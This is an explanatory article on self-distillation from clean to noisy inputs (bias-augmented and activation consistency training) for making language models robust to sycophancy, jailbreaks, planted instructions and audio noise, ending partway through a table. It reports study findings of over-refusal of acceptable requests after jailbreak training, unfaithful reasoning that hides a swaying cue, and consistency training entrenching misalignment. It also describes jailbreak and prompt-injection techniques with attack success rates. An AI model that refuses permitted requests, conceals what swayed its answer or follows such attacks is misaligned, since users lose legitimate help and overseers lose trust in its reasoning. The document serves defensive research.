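# Self-distillation from clean to noisy inputs as a robustness method for language models

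## What the method does and the terms it needs

Self-distillation from clean to noisy inputs is a training method for language models, including those that also take in sound or images, that aims to make them robust. A robust model that answers a plain question well still answers it well when the question comes with a misleading hint, a hidden instruction or background noise. In its basic form, the method needs no reference answers. One copy of the model receives the input without the disturbance, a second copy receives the same input with it, and training makes the second copy behave more like the first.

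Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with whatever its user believes, is a simple case. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) built training pairs from multiple-choice questions. In their illustration, the clean input asks what 2+2 is and offers two options, (A) 5 and (B) 4. The noisy input adds "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before the question, which makes a sycophantic model more likely to pick A. To correct this, the researchers first run the model on the clean question and save whatever it writes, here a response that selects B. They then fine-tune the model on the noisy question paired with that response, adjusting the model's weights to make the response more probable. This requires no label marking B as correct, because the target is the model's own response to the clean question.

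This recipe, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), is a form of consistency training. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, use that term for any procedure that encourages similar outputs or internal states across related inputs or ways of sampling, without labelled targets. Some of these procedures treat the related inputs equally. For example, one asks the model for an answer in several formats and keeps the answer only if it is the same in enough of them. Clean-to-noisy training instead takes the model's outputs or internal states on the clean input as the reference and trains the model to match them on the noisy input.

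### Teacher, student and stop-gradient

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, which has about 248,000 entries in a current small model such as Qwen3.5-2B. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. A user's wrong guess does harm by shifting probability in this distribution from one continuation to another.

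Distillation trains one model, the student, on guidance from another, the teacher. The guidance can be text that the teacher wrote, as in the sum above, or the teacher's next-token distribution. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that a distribution (a "soft target") carries more information than a single label because it includes the teacher's relative preferences among the alternatives. Training can compare the student with the teacher on a fixed text or on a response that the student has just produced. Training on the student's own responses is called on-policy.

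Distillation usually trains a small model to imitate a larger one. In self-distillation, the teacher and the student come from the same model, so the teacher's advantage must come from its input. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) examines a version in which the teacher receives a problem with its reference solution and the student receives only the problem. In clean-to-noisy training, the teacher receives a clean version of the question without a solution, and the student receives a noisy version.

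Training computes a gradient, the direction in which to change each weight so that the mismatch between teacher and student shrinks. When one model plays both roles and both depend on the same trainable weights, the mismatch also shrinks if the clean-input behaviour moves towards the noisy-input behaviour, which is the opposite of the goal. *Self-Boosting Vision-Language Models with Noisy Student On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a worse possible outcome, where the model brings the mismatch to zero by producing the same output for every input. A stop-gradient treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed numbers during each update, which blocks both ways of shrinking the mismatch. The teacher may still change between updates. That paper's method copies the student's latest weights into the teacher at every step, whereas Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) freeze the teacher throughout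 training in *EchoDistill*, a method for models that process audio.

### KL divergence, forward and reverse

Matching distributions requires a number for how far apart they are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same options $a$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

It equals zero when the two distributions are identical and is positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

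Take invented figures for the question about 2+2. On the clean input the model gives B a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.1. With the user's guess in front, the figures are 0.6 and 0.4. Forward KL puts the teacher first and averages over the teacher's distribution:

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}=0.3649-0.1386\approx 0.226\ \text{nats}.$$

Reverse KL puts the student first and averages over the student's distribution:

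$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1}=-0.2433+0.5545\approx 0.311\ \text{nats}.$$

In the forward sum, the positive term comes from B, to which the student assigns too little probability. In the reverse sum, it comes from A, to which the student assigns too much, and is weighted by the student's probability for A, 0.4.

With two options and a student that can match the teacher exactly, forward and reverse KL both reach zero when the student's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The choice between them matters more when the student cannot match the teacher exactly. Song and Zheng illustrate this with a teacher distribution that has two separate peaks and a student limited to a single bell curve. Minimising forward KL gives a wide curve that covers both peaks but also puts substantial probability in the empty space between them. Minimising reverse KL gives a curve that sits close to one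 peak and neglects the other. Forward KL thus penalises the student for giving low probability to answers that the teacher gave high probability, while reverse KL penalises it for giving high probability to answers that the teacher gave low probability.

The same quantities can also measure how far training has moved a model from its original behaviour. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026), a defence for models that use software tools, computes both directions on harmless questions for this purpose.

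### Accuracy is one thing and agreement another

An evaluation of this method needs three measurements, because each can change without the others: accuracy on clean inputs, accuracy on noisy inputs, and agreement, which is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer to the clean and noisy versions.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 clean questions correctly. Noise turns 25 of those answers wrong. Of the 20 wrong answers, noise turns 5 right, changes 7 to a different wrong answer and leaves 8 unchanged. Accuracy on noisy inputs is then 60%, and agreement between clean and noisy answers is 63%. Training that only returns those 7 answers to the original wrong ones raises agreement to 70% but leaves accuracy at 60%. Training that achieves full agreement, with the clean answers unchanged, raises noisy accuracy to 80%, because the model regains 25 correct answers and loses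 the 5 that noise had turned right.

Published results show the same split between agreement and accuracy. Luo and colleagues trained Step-Audio-2-mini to answer questions about speech recordings with noise ten times as powerful as the signal (a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 decibels). Agreement between its clean and noisy answers rose from 69.15% to 74.89%, while its accuracy on the noisy recordings went from 55.42% to 55.29%.

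*AnchorPrompt* (Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper case, without any training. The audio model Qwen2.5-Omni was given a hand-written instruction to rely on audible evidence and to say it could not determine the answer when there was too little evidence. On noisy recordings from MMAR, a benchmark of audio reasoning questions, agreement rose slightly, from 76.3% to 77.5%, but accuracy fell from 46.2% to 35.6%. Refusals account for much of this. On the clean recordings, the refusal rate rose from 14.4% to 33.4% and accuracy fell from 54.2% to 43.3%. Refusing both the clean and noisy versions of a question counts as agreement, so, as Mousavi and colleagues note, a model that always refuses is perfectly consistent.

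Their measure compares a trained model's answers to noisy inputs with the same trained model's answers to clean inputs. Training can change the clean answers too, so a high score does not show that the model still behaves as the original did. The score therefore has to be read alongside clean accuracy.

### Three kinds of noise

"Noisy" covers disturbances that call for different treatment.

An irrelevant cue is an addition to the prompt that leaves the question intact and should not affect the model's response. Examples include a user's opinion, a remark that an expert usually picks option B, and a fictional story around a request that the model would refuse if made directly. Typing errors also count as long as the question stays legible.

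Planted instructions are commands that an attacker hides in material the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A model cannot defend itself by ignoring every instruction it finds in such material, because some are legitimate: a website may say that the user must enter a code sent to their inbox. Dhouib and colleagues therefore state the goal as an equation between two models reading two contexts,

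$$B_{\theta}(\tilde c)\equiv B_{\theta_0}(c).$$

Here $c$ is the clean context, $\tilde c$ is the same context with the attacker's text inside a tool's output, and $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the weights of the original and trained models. $B$ is the distribution over everything the model does next in the task. The sign $\equiv$ means that two distributions match on two outcomes taken jointly, whether the user's request succeeds and whether the attacker's goal succeeds. Under attack, the trained model should complete tasks as often as the original does without an attack, and it should serve the attacker only as often as the original does by accident.

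The third kind is corruption that destroys information. Added hiss, silenced stretches of a recording and reduced image resolution all remove some of the evidence, and when severe enough they remove the part the answer depends on. In their training data, Mousavi and colleagues kept the clean answer as the target for white noise at signal-to-noise ratios from 20 down to −10 decibels, and for recordings with up to 80% of the sound silenced. They replaced it with "CANNOT DETERMINE" for complete silence and for noise at −20 decibels, which has a hundred times the power of the signal. The −20 decibel cut-off is a judgement call, and they concede that some questions may still be answerable at that level.

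### Two assumptions

The method assumes that the model's behaviour on clean inputs is good. Irpan and colleagues state that consistency training teaches no new good behaviour and only makes existing good behaviour harder to dislodge. Mousavi and colleagues keep the teacher's answer as the target even when it contradicts the answer key. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, argue that a model can be consistently deceptive as easily as it can be consistently helpful, and that pressure towards consistency may entrench either habit.

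The method also assumes that the noisy input still contains the information needed to answer. Luo and colleagues assume that a clean recording and its noisy version carry the same meaning for the task, so any change in the model's next-token probabilities shows that the noise altered a decision. This holds as long as the student could, in principle, recover the answer from the noisy recording. If that recording is silent, the student can reproduce the teacher's answer only by guessing from the wording of the question and its options, and training reinforces this guessing.

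The added material must also not give a good reason to change the answer, a requirement that gets less attention. Mousavi and colleagues inserted a synthetic voice naming a wrong option only on SAKURA, a benchmark that mostly asks for identification (which animal, which language), because on their two reasoning benchmarks an extra spoken word could change what the recording meant. The same problem arises in text. In one of Africa and Mani's training pairs, a user asks what to do with a small emergency fund, and the noisy version adds that the user will take significant risks for higher returns. A competent adviser might well want to know that, in which case a model that has learned to disregard the sentence would be ignoring useful information.

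### Where the idea came from

The idea predates today's language models and came from work on a different problem, the shortage of labelled data. Even without a label, a photograph can help train an image classifier, because the classifier's prediction should stay the same when the picture changes slightly.

Virtual adversarial training was an early version of self-distillation from clean to noisy inputs. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced it, and *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) described it in full. Where no label exists, the technique uses the model's current prediction on the clean input as the training target. It searches, within a size limit, for the small change to the input that shifts the model's output most, and trains the model to resist that change. It uses this search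 instead of random noise because earlier work had found that a classifier trained to withstand random noise often remains fragile in one particular direction.

Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, worked on the teacher instead. They describe an older design, the Γ model, which evaluated each image with and without noise and penalised the difference. They also name its weakness. Because the model makes its own targets, the targets may be wrong, and a model that gives them too much weight stops learning anything new; they call this confirmation bias. Their remedy, Mean Teacher, builds the teacher from a running average of the student's weights,

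$$\theta'_t=\alpha\,\theta'_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_t,$$

with $\alpha$ at 0.999 for most of training, and treats the teacher as a constant in each update. On photographs of house numbers with only 250 labels, the error rate was 4.35%, against 9.69% for a comparable method that used the current weights as teacher and 27.77% for training on the labels alone. Mean Teacher added noise on both sides, so it contributed the averaged teacher and not the contrast between clean and noisy views. *DASH* (2026), a speech-recognition method, combines the two: an averaged teacher hears the clean recording and the student hears the noisy one.

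Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, applied that contrast at scale. A teacher trained on labelled photographs assigned labels to clean, unlabelled ones from a pool of 300 million. A student at least as large as the teacher then learned to reproduce those labels from distorted copies, while parts of its network were randomly switched off. The student scored 88.4% on the standard ImageNet test, about three points above a baseline with the same architecture trained without the method. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that most classifiers get wrong, it scored 83.7%, against 49.6% for the baseline. The student also trained on far more images than the baseline, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to the noise.

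Xie, Dai and colleagues had published the closest earlier work on text a few months before, in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (2019). They argued that how well consistency training works depends on the quality of the noise, and they replaced simple random noise with varied, realistic edits. For text they used back-translation, translating an English sentence into French and back to get a paraphrase. They computed the target with a fixed copy of the current weights, which amounts to a stop-gradient. With 20 labelled film reviews, their classifier had an error rate of 4.20%, better than the previous best model, which had trained on 25,000. They stated as a condition of their analysis that the edit must leave the correct label unchanged. Irpan and colleagues place their own work in this line of research.

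### How it differs from training on noisy inputs with correct labels

The obvious alternative is to add noise to the training questions and keep the correct answers as targets. The two methods differ even when the model's clean answer is right, as in the 2+2 example. With the correct answer as the target, the target probability for B is 1. At the student's current 0.6, the loss is $-\ln 0.6$, or 0.511 nats, and it keeps falling as the probability rises past 0.9 towards 1. With the teacher's distribution as the target, the loss is $-0.9\ln 0.6-0.1\ln 0.4$, or 0.551 nats. Of this, 0.325 is the teacher's own uncertainty, which no change in the student can remove, and the remaining 0.226 is the forward KL from before. This loss is lowest when the student gives B a probability of 0.9, so the student ends up as unsure as the model was on the clean question.

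When the clean answer is wrong, self-distillation teaches the student to repeat the mistake under noise, whereas training on labels corrects it. Labelled training is better in such cases, but many tasks have no labels. There is no answer key for how an assistant should word a refusal or finish a long errand across several websites. Irpan and colleagues add that stored answers go out of date. A developer may revise its guidelines after the answers were written, or the answers may come from an older and weaker model, and training on them then makes the newer model worse. Using fresh targets from the current model avoids both problems.

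Luo and colleagues object to labels for a different reason. A correct final answer does not show where the reasoning in a noisy response went wrong, whereas a clean-input teacher can be compared with the student at every token. Their method still uses labels to reward correct answers, through a variant of group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several responses to the same input against each other. It gives a bonus for agreement with the teacher only when the answer is right.

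## Training on the answers a model gives to clean prompts

The simplest way to train a model to respond to noisy prompts as it does to clean ones is to have it copy the answers it gave to the clean versions. BCT does this with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

In symbols, the developer samples an answer $y$ to a clean prompt $x$ from the model with its initial weights $\theta_0$, then fine-tunes the weights $\theta$ on $y$ given the noisy prompt $\tilde x$. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, write out the loss, which for one pair is

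$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCT}}(\theta)=-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid\tilde x),\qquad y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)$ is the probability the model gives to the whole response, and its logarithm is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Every token of the saved answer is therefore a target, so the model trains on the reasoning and tone as well as the final letter.

Faults in the saved answers also carry over to the trained model. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Some of its clean responses hit the length limit, and the researchers' software saved the unfinished text as an answer with no reasoning. Fine-tuning on these examples taught the model to skip its reasoning, and the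 trained model collapsed. Removing them left 12,266 of 14,222 pairs.

A saved answer is also only one sample of what the model might have written. In the 2+2 example, a developer who samples in proportion to the model's own probabilities (a temperature of 1) saves B nine times in ten and A once in ten. The average loss is then 0.551 nats, exactly as for a target made of the teacher's full distribution. The same holds for whole responses:

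$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\right]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x)\big)+H\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The last term, the entropy of the clean answers, does not depend on $\theta$, so on average BCT minimises the forward KL divergence, though it estimates this divergence from very few samples per question. If the developer instead always takes the most probable token, as Han and colleagues did for their sycophancy data, the target is B every time, and training pushes the student towards certainty, as a correct label would.

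### The first experiments, on biased reasoning

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced BCT in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* to address a problem with the reasoning that models write before answering. A cue in the prompt can sway a model towards an answer, and the written reasoning then supports that answer without mentioning the cue. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 wrote in response to a clean prompt that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants. When the prompt favoured a different option, it wrote that the oil breaks down and makes more nutrients available.

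They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 pairs, half with written reasoning and half with bare answers. The only training cue was a user's suggestion of an answer, which GPT-4 rephrased in 64 ways. The suggested option was picked at random, so it was sometimes correct. They wanted the model's reasoning to be unrelated to the suggestion, and suggestions that were always wrong might have taught it to reject whatever a user proposed. They also mixed in 10,000 other prompts with GPT-3.5's own responses to preserve general instruction-following. To isolate the effect of pairing clean answers with cued prompts, they gave a control model the same amount of fine-tuning on clean answers to clean prompts.

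Their main measure is the biased reasoning rate, which is how much more often the model picks a particular wrong option when the prompt points to it than when the prompt does not. For "Are you sure?" and answer order, they instead measured how often the model changed its answer. The test questions came from datasets not used in training.

| Cue | What the prompt contains | GPT-3.5 (%) | Control (%) | BCT (%) |
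|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | A user's opinion that one option is right | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| "Are you sure?" | A challenge to a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Post hoc | A wrong answer in the model's own earlier turn | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Wrong example | A worked example with the wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Wrong argument | Reasoning in favour of a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
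| Black squares | A mark beside right answers in the examples, then beside a wrong option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Hindsight | Bets whose outcomes match their expected value, then one whose outcome does not | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Distractor fact | An irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Answer order | Two options in swapped order | 51 | 48 | 49 |

BCT cut biased reasoning by 86% on the trained cue. On the eight other cues, Chua and colleagues report an average fall from 43% to 27%, a reduction of 37%. The control model also improved, by 28% on the trained cue and 12% on the others, so some of the benefit came from further training on the model's own clean answers. Training with a single phrasing of the user's suggestion reduced bias on other cues by only 20%, so varying the cue helped considerably. Training on answers without reasoning still reduced bias in written reasoning by 30%.

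The exceptions suggest that the model learned to disregard several kinds of misleading material but did not become less sensitive to wording in general. BCT did no better than the control on answer order, where there is no added text to ignore and no clean version, since options have to come in some order. Training also did not make answers steadier when GPT-4 reworded the questions. The entropy of answers across ten rewordings was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after it, for both BCT and the control. Imran and colleagues later found that BCT did not, on average, reduce the effect of unfamiliar cues on gpt-oss-20b, and that it makes models less likely to mention a cue that still sways them.

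In Chua and colleagues' tests, BCT lowered accuracy on clean questions only slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, close to the control's 61.1%. Accuracy fell more, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes. A model that has learned to discount users' mistakes may do so even when the task is to reproduce them.

In a manual check of responses to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses contained biased but coherent reasoning that supported the wrong answer. BCT reduced this to 15.1%. A human grader who does not know the right answer could easily approve such reasoning, and training on the grader's approval would then reward it, which is one reason to train without labels.

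### Fresh answers and two kinds of staleness

The answers used in BCT have to come from the model that is about to be trained. Reusing answers from an earlier model would save generating and checking new ones, but they go out of date. Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who extended BCT to jailbreaks, use the term specification staleness for answers that follow old guidelines. They use capability staleness for answers from a weaker model, and training on these can make the new model worse, even at unrelated tasks.

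In a post about the work, Irpan, Turner and colleagues describe an advantage of fresh answers that their experiments do not measure. When a developer changes which requests the model refuses, or the tone it takes, BCT extends the change from clean prompts to noisy ones, so the developer does not have to rewrite a separate dataset.

Even with fresh answers, someone still has to choose the clean prompts, write the cues and filter out cases in which the clean answer is bad. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts where the model's clean response was a refusal, because training on unsafe answers could make the model consistently unsafe. Consistency training more broadly carries a similar risk. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* reports that it generally amplified sycophancy in models that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

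### Preference optimisation and recontextualization

As a baseline, Irpan and colleagues used the same pairs of prompts for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a preferred and a dispreferred response to one prompt. They trained on the noisy prompt, with the model's answer to the clean prompt as the preferred response and its answer to the noisy prompt as the dispreferred one, whereas BCT uses only the clean answer.

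DPO raises the probability of the clean answer relative to the noisy one, so it can meet this objective by making the noisy answer much less likely without making the clean answer any more likely. The model also learns nothing from DPO when the two answers are identical, whereas BCT still trains it on the saved answer. Irpan and colleagues regard this form of DPO as a variant of BCT that also pushes the model away from its current bad behaviour.

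They also class BCT as a kind of recontextualization, which they credit to Azarbal and colleagues. In recontextualization, a model writes a response under a prompt that encourages good behaviour, then trains as if it had written that response to a prompt asking for bad behaviour. The two prompts may therefore contain different requests, whereas in BCT they contain the same request and differ only in a cue that should not affect the answer, which justifies using one answer for both.

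Han and colleagues varied the prompts in another way. Their model wrote the target answers with a safety guideline in its prompt, such as a warning that children under 24 months should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes. The training prompt contained only the user's question. This teaches the model to recall a fact without a reminder, but it is not clean-to-noisy training, because the training prompt contains nothing for the model to ignore.

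### Matching activations instead of answers

Training a model to copy its answers to clean prompts constrains what it writes, but not the internal computation that produces the answer. Irpan and colleagues proposed activation consistency training (ACT) to act on that computation. As a language model processes a prompt, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. ACT trains the model to produce the same numbers, called activations, on the noisy prompt as on the clean one.

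Before training, the researchers used activation patching to test whether matching activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, on a clean multiple-choice question and recorded its activations. They then ran it on the same question with a sycophantic cue and replaced its activations with the recorded ones at every layer and every position in the prompt. They padded the clean prompt so that the lengths matched, and they did not patch activations while the model wrote its response.

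The model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time with patching and 49% without it. The researchers suggest that the remaining 14% of patched cases were either ordinary factual errors or cases in which the model attended to the cue again after patching stopped. Patching only layer 20 gave a rate of 65%.

ACT tries to make the model produce these patched activations unaided. Its loss is the average squared distance

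$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\left[\left\|h_{\theta,t,\ell}(\tilde x)-\operatorname{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0,t,\ell}(x)\big)\right\|^2\right],$$

where $h_{\theta,t,\ell}$ is the residual stream at token $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $\operatorname{sg}$ is the stop-gradient. The clean activations come from the original weights and stay fixed. The loss covers the prompt alone, so training needs no saved response.

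ACT averages only over the longest ending that the two prompts share. Tokens inside the cue have no counterpart in the clean prompt, and when Irpan and colleagues tried to match every position, training led to divergent behaviour. Tokens before the cue need no correction because the model reads from left to right, so the cue cannot affect them. In "I like answer A, but what do you think? What is 2+2?", the shared ending is all of "What is 2+2?", which gives ACT plenty of tokens to match. If the cue comes last, the shared ending may shrink to the few tokens that close every prompt. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens ACT against jailbreaks that add text at the end, although ACT still reduced them.

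Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's suggestion 64.0% of the time when trained this way, compared with 48.9% before training and 86% with patching. Updating only the second half of the layers gave 60.0%, which suggests that the processing behind sycophancy is not confined to the later layers.

### Results on sycophancy

The main experiments covered four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, with its extended reasoning turned off. The training questions followed Chua and colleagues' set-up, and the researchers tested the models on MMLU questions with a user's wrong suggestion added. For the stale baseline, they fine-tuned on the answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo had written for Chua and colleagues. They tried several learning rates for each method and chose the run that best balanced avoiding sycophancy with answering ordinary MMLU questions correctly.

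The figures below are the percentages of questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion.

| Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT | DPO | Stale answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 | 81.4 |

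BCT and ACT performed about equally well on the Gemma models, with gains of roughly 10 to 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve. BCT added about 3 points, and ACT's gain was within the margin of error. DPO worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini considerably more sycophantic. BCT changed accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions by less than 2 points, in most cases upwards, while ACT lowered it by about 2.5 points on Gemma 2 2B and on Gemini.

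Later comparisons have been less even. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models and found that matching internal states clearly beat BCT on sycophancy. One of the paper's new methods matches attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and it reduced biased reasoning on unfamiliar cues to about 2% of its original level. The new methods also avoid the shared-ending rule by lining up the text that the two prompts have in common, wherever it occurs.

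Han and colleagues used BCT as a baseline for their own method and found that it helped modestly. Averaged over three open-weight models, the share of answers that followed a user's wrong suggestion fell from 15.4% to 11.2%. The suggestions were always wrong in both training and testing, so a model that had only learned to distrust suggestions would also have scored well. The side effects were worse than in the earlier work. gpt-oss-20b lost between 15 and 35 percentage points on three tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following. Their models reasoned at length before answering, whereas Irpan and colleagues had switched Gemini's reasoning off. Copying long stretches of reasoning may be riskier than copying short answers, although neither experiment tested this directly.

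### Results on jailbreaks, and the cost in refusals

A jailbreak surrounds a harmful request with material designed to get past a model's refusal training, such as a role to play or a long list of harmless requests. The clean prompt is the bare request, and the training target is the model's own refusal. Irpan and colleagues paired harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, with disguised versions, and kept the pairs in which the model refused the bare request but complied with the disguised one. This left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model.

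The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests in the ClearHarm and WildguardTest test sets that the model fulfilled. XSTest and WildJailbreak contain acceptable requests that look harmful, which a good model should answer. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percentages, were as follows:

| Method | ClearHarm attacks that succeeded | WildguardTest attacks that succeeded | XSTest requests answered | WildJailbreak requests answered |
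|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| Stale answers | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |

BCT nearly eliminated successful attacks on ClearHarm, but the model also began to refuse about a quarter of the acceptable WildJailbreak requests. The training data partly explain this over-refusal. Every target was a refusal, so a model could reduce its loss by refusing anything that resembled a jailbreak, whether or not the request inside was harmful. Developers usually include acceptable requests that look suspicious, paired with helpful answers, but Irpan and colleagues left these out to compare the methods in isolation. They expect that adding them would fix the problem, but did not test this. Their choice of run also contributed, since some BCT runs lost less helpfulness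 but made smaller safety gains.

How much the training lowered these scores is uncertain, partly because XSTest had only 86 items here and WildJailbreak 105. The fall on WildJailbreak is too large to be chance, but the margins of error for the trained and untrained models overlap on XSTest. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers. On deliberately difficult cases, the researchers agreed with 91% of its verdicts on harmful answers but only 79% of its verdicts on refusals. The attacks mixed jailbreak styles from training with new ones, so the 2.9% does not measure resistance to unfamiliar attacks alone.

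ACT reduced attack success less than BCT did, but it also led to fewer refusals of acceptable requests. On the Gemma models, the share of acceptable requests answered stayed almost the same or rose slightly. ACT's protection varied widely between models. On ClearHarm, it cut attack success from 71.3% to 13.5% on Gemma 2 27B, but only from 76.4% to 56.3% on Gemma 3 27B. BCT brought the same two models down to 3.5% and 11.0%. Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT teaches the model to recognise unsafe prompts in a way that misses many attacks but rarely mistakes a harmless request for one. ACT-trained Gemini also tended to explain its refusals more, or to stay in the requested role while withholding the dangerous information, whereas BCT-trained Gemini refused outright.

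Other groups have had mixed success with BCT on jailbreaks. Han and colleagues reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from 32–38% to 0–4% on three models. On gpt-oss-20b, however, BCT caused heavy over-refusal and reduced accuracy on all three general tests to below 10%. Overtraining is a plausible cause, because they trained that model for nine passes over data built from 100 harmful prompts, while Irpan and colleagues made a single pass over a larger set. Gautam and colleagues saw no benefit from BCT on ClearHarm with Gemma 3 27B, where attack success was 49% before training and 51% after, although Irpan and colleagues had reported a large fall for a model of the same generation and size. The two groups used different training data and attacks, and these choices evidently affect how well BCT works.

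### Whether the two methods do the same thing

BCT and ACT gave similar results on sycophancy, so Irpan and colleagues checked whether one was indirectly producing the other's effect. They tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B with each method. BCT made the activations on clean and noisy prompts move further apart, and ACT did not meaningfully raise the probability of the clean answers, so the methods produce similar behaviour through different internal changes. Gautam and colleagues found the same division when they compared the average shift each method causes in the smaller Gemma 3 model's activations. ACT and their two new methods moved the activations in similar directions, while BCT's shift was unrelated to theirs at some points in the network and opposed at others.

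Combining BCT and ACT did not help, even though they work in different ways. Irpan and colleagues applied both losses to Gemini 2.5 Flash at once, using the best settings for each. Averaged over the two attack sets, 6.6% of jailbreaks succeeded, compared with 5.7% for BCT alone. The model answered 75.7% of acceptable requests, compared with 75.5% for BCT alone. ACT works best with a loss weight of $10^{-4}$, compared with 1 for BCT, so BCT's gradients may have outweighed ACT's.

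The choice between them matters more for some problems. ACT needs a shared stretch of prompt in which the cue's influence shows up, but some failures arise in the response or build up over a conversation. In one attack, the user writes the opening words of the model's reply, so that the model continues as if it had already agreed. Gautam and colleagues found that BCT stopped these attacks completely, while the internal methods had almost nothing to match. BCT also nearly eliminated the distressed replies that Gemma 3 27B gives after a user repeatedly rejects its work, while the internal methods made them worse. However, BCT training on calm replies raised the model's jailbreak rate from 49% to 87%. The researchers think the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, when the right response to a jailbreak is to refuse.

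### How much freshness mattered

The evidence on capability staleness is mixed. The strongest support comes from sycophancy training on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers reduced MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%, while training on fresh answers reduced it only to 89.1%. GPT-3.5-Turbo was much weaker than Gemini, but it also came from another developer and wrote in a different style, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of capability.

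For jailbreaks, the stale answers came from the previous generation of the same model family. On Gemini, training on stale answers let more attacks succeed than BCT did but preserved far more helpfulness on WildJailbreak (87.5% against 73.1%). On Gemma 3 4B, stale answers cut ClearHarm attack success to 3.9%, against 33.7% for BCT, but the model answered fewer acceptable requests than it did with BCT. MMLU accuracy after jailbreak training was 0.5 to 1.6 points lower with stale answers on all three models tested. Irpan and colleagues suggest that the older models may not have been outdated enough to do much harm.

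The argument about specification staleness is based on the design of the method, not on an experiment. Fresh answers will follow new guidelines only if the model already follows them on clean prompts. A developer who changes the guidelines therefore has to train the model to follow them before generating the BCT answers.

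## Matching token probabilities on fixed text

BCT keeps only the text of a model's answer to the clean input, but a developer can also store the next-token probabilities behind it. The teacher still writes its response in advance from the clean input, but training moves the student's whole next-token distribution towards the teacher's at every token of that response. The student reads the noisy input followed by the teacher's text, so its predictions can be compared with the teacher's token by token, however much noise precedes the response.

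### What the extra probabilities teach

In this example, an assistant that uses software tools must choose its next step, and we treat each possible step as a single token. The invented figures below give the teacher's probabilities on the clean input and the student's on the noisy one. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, and one small training step changes each of the student's logits in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability. Training on a saved answer sets the target probability to 1 for one option and 0 for the rest.

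| Next step | Teacher | Student | Change from the full distribution | Change from a saved answer that opens the inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
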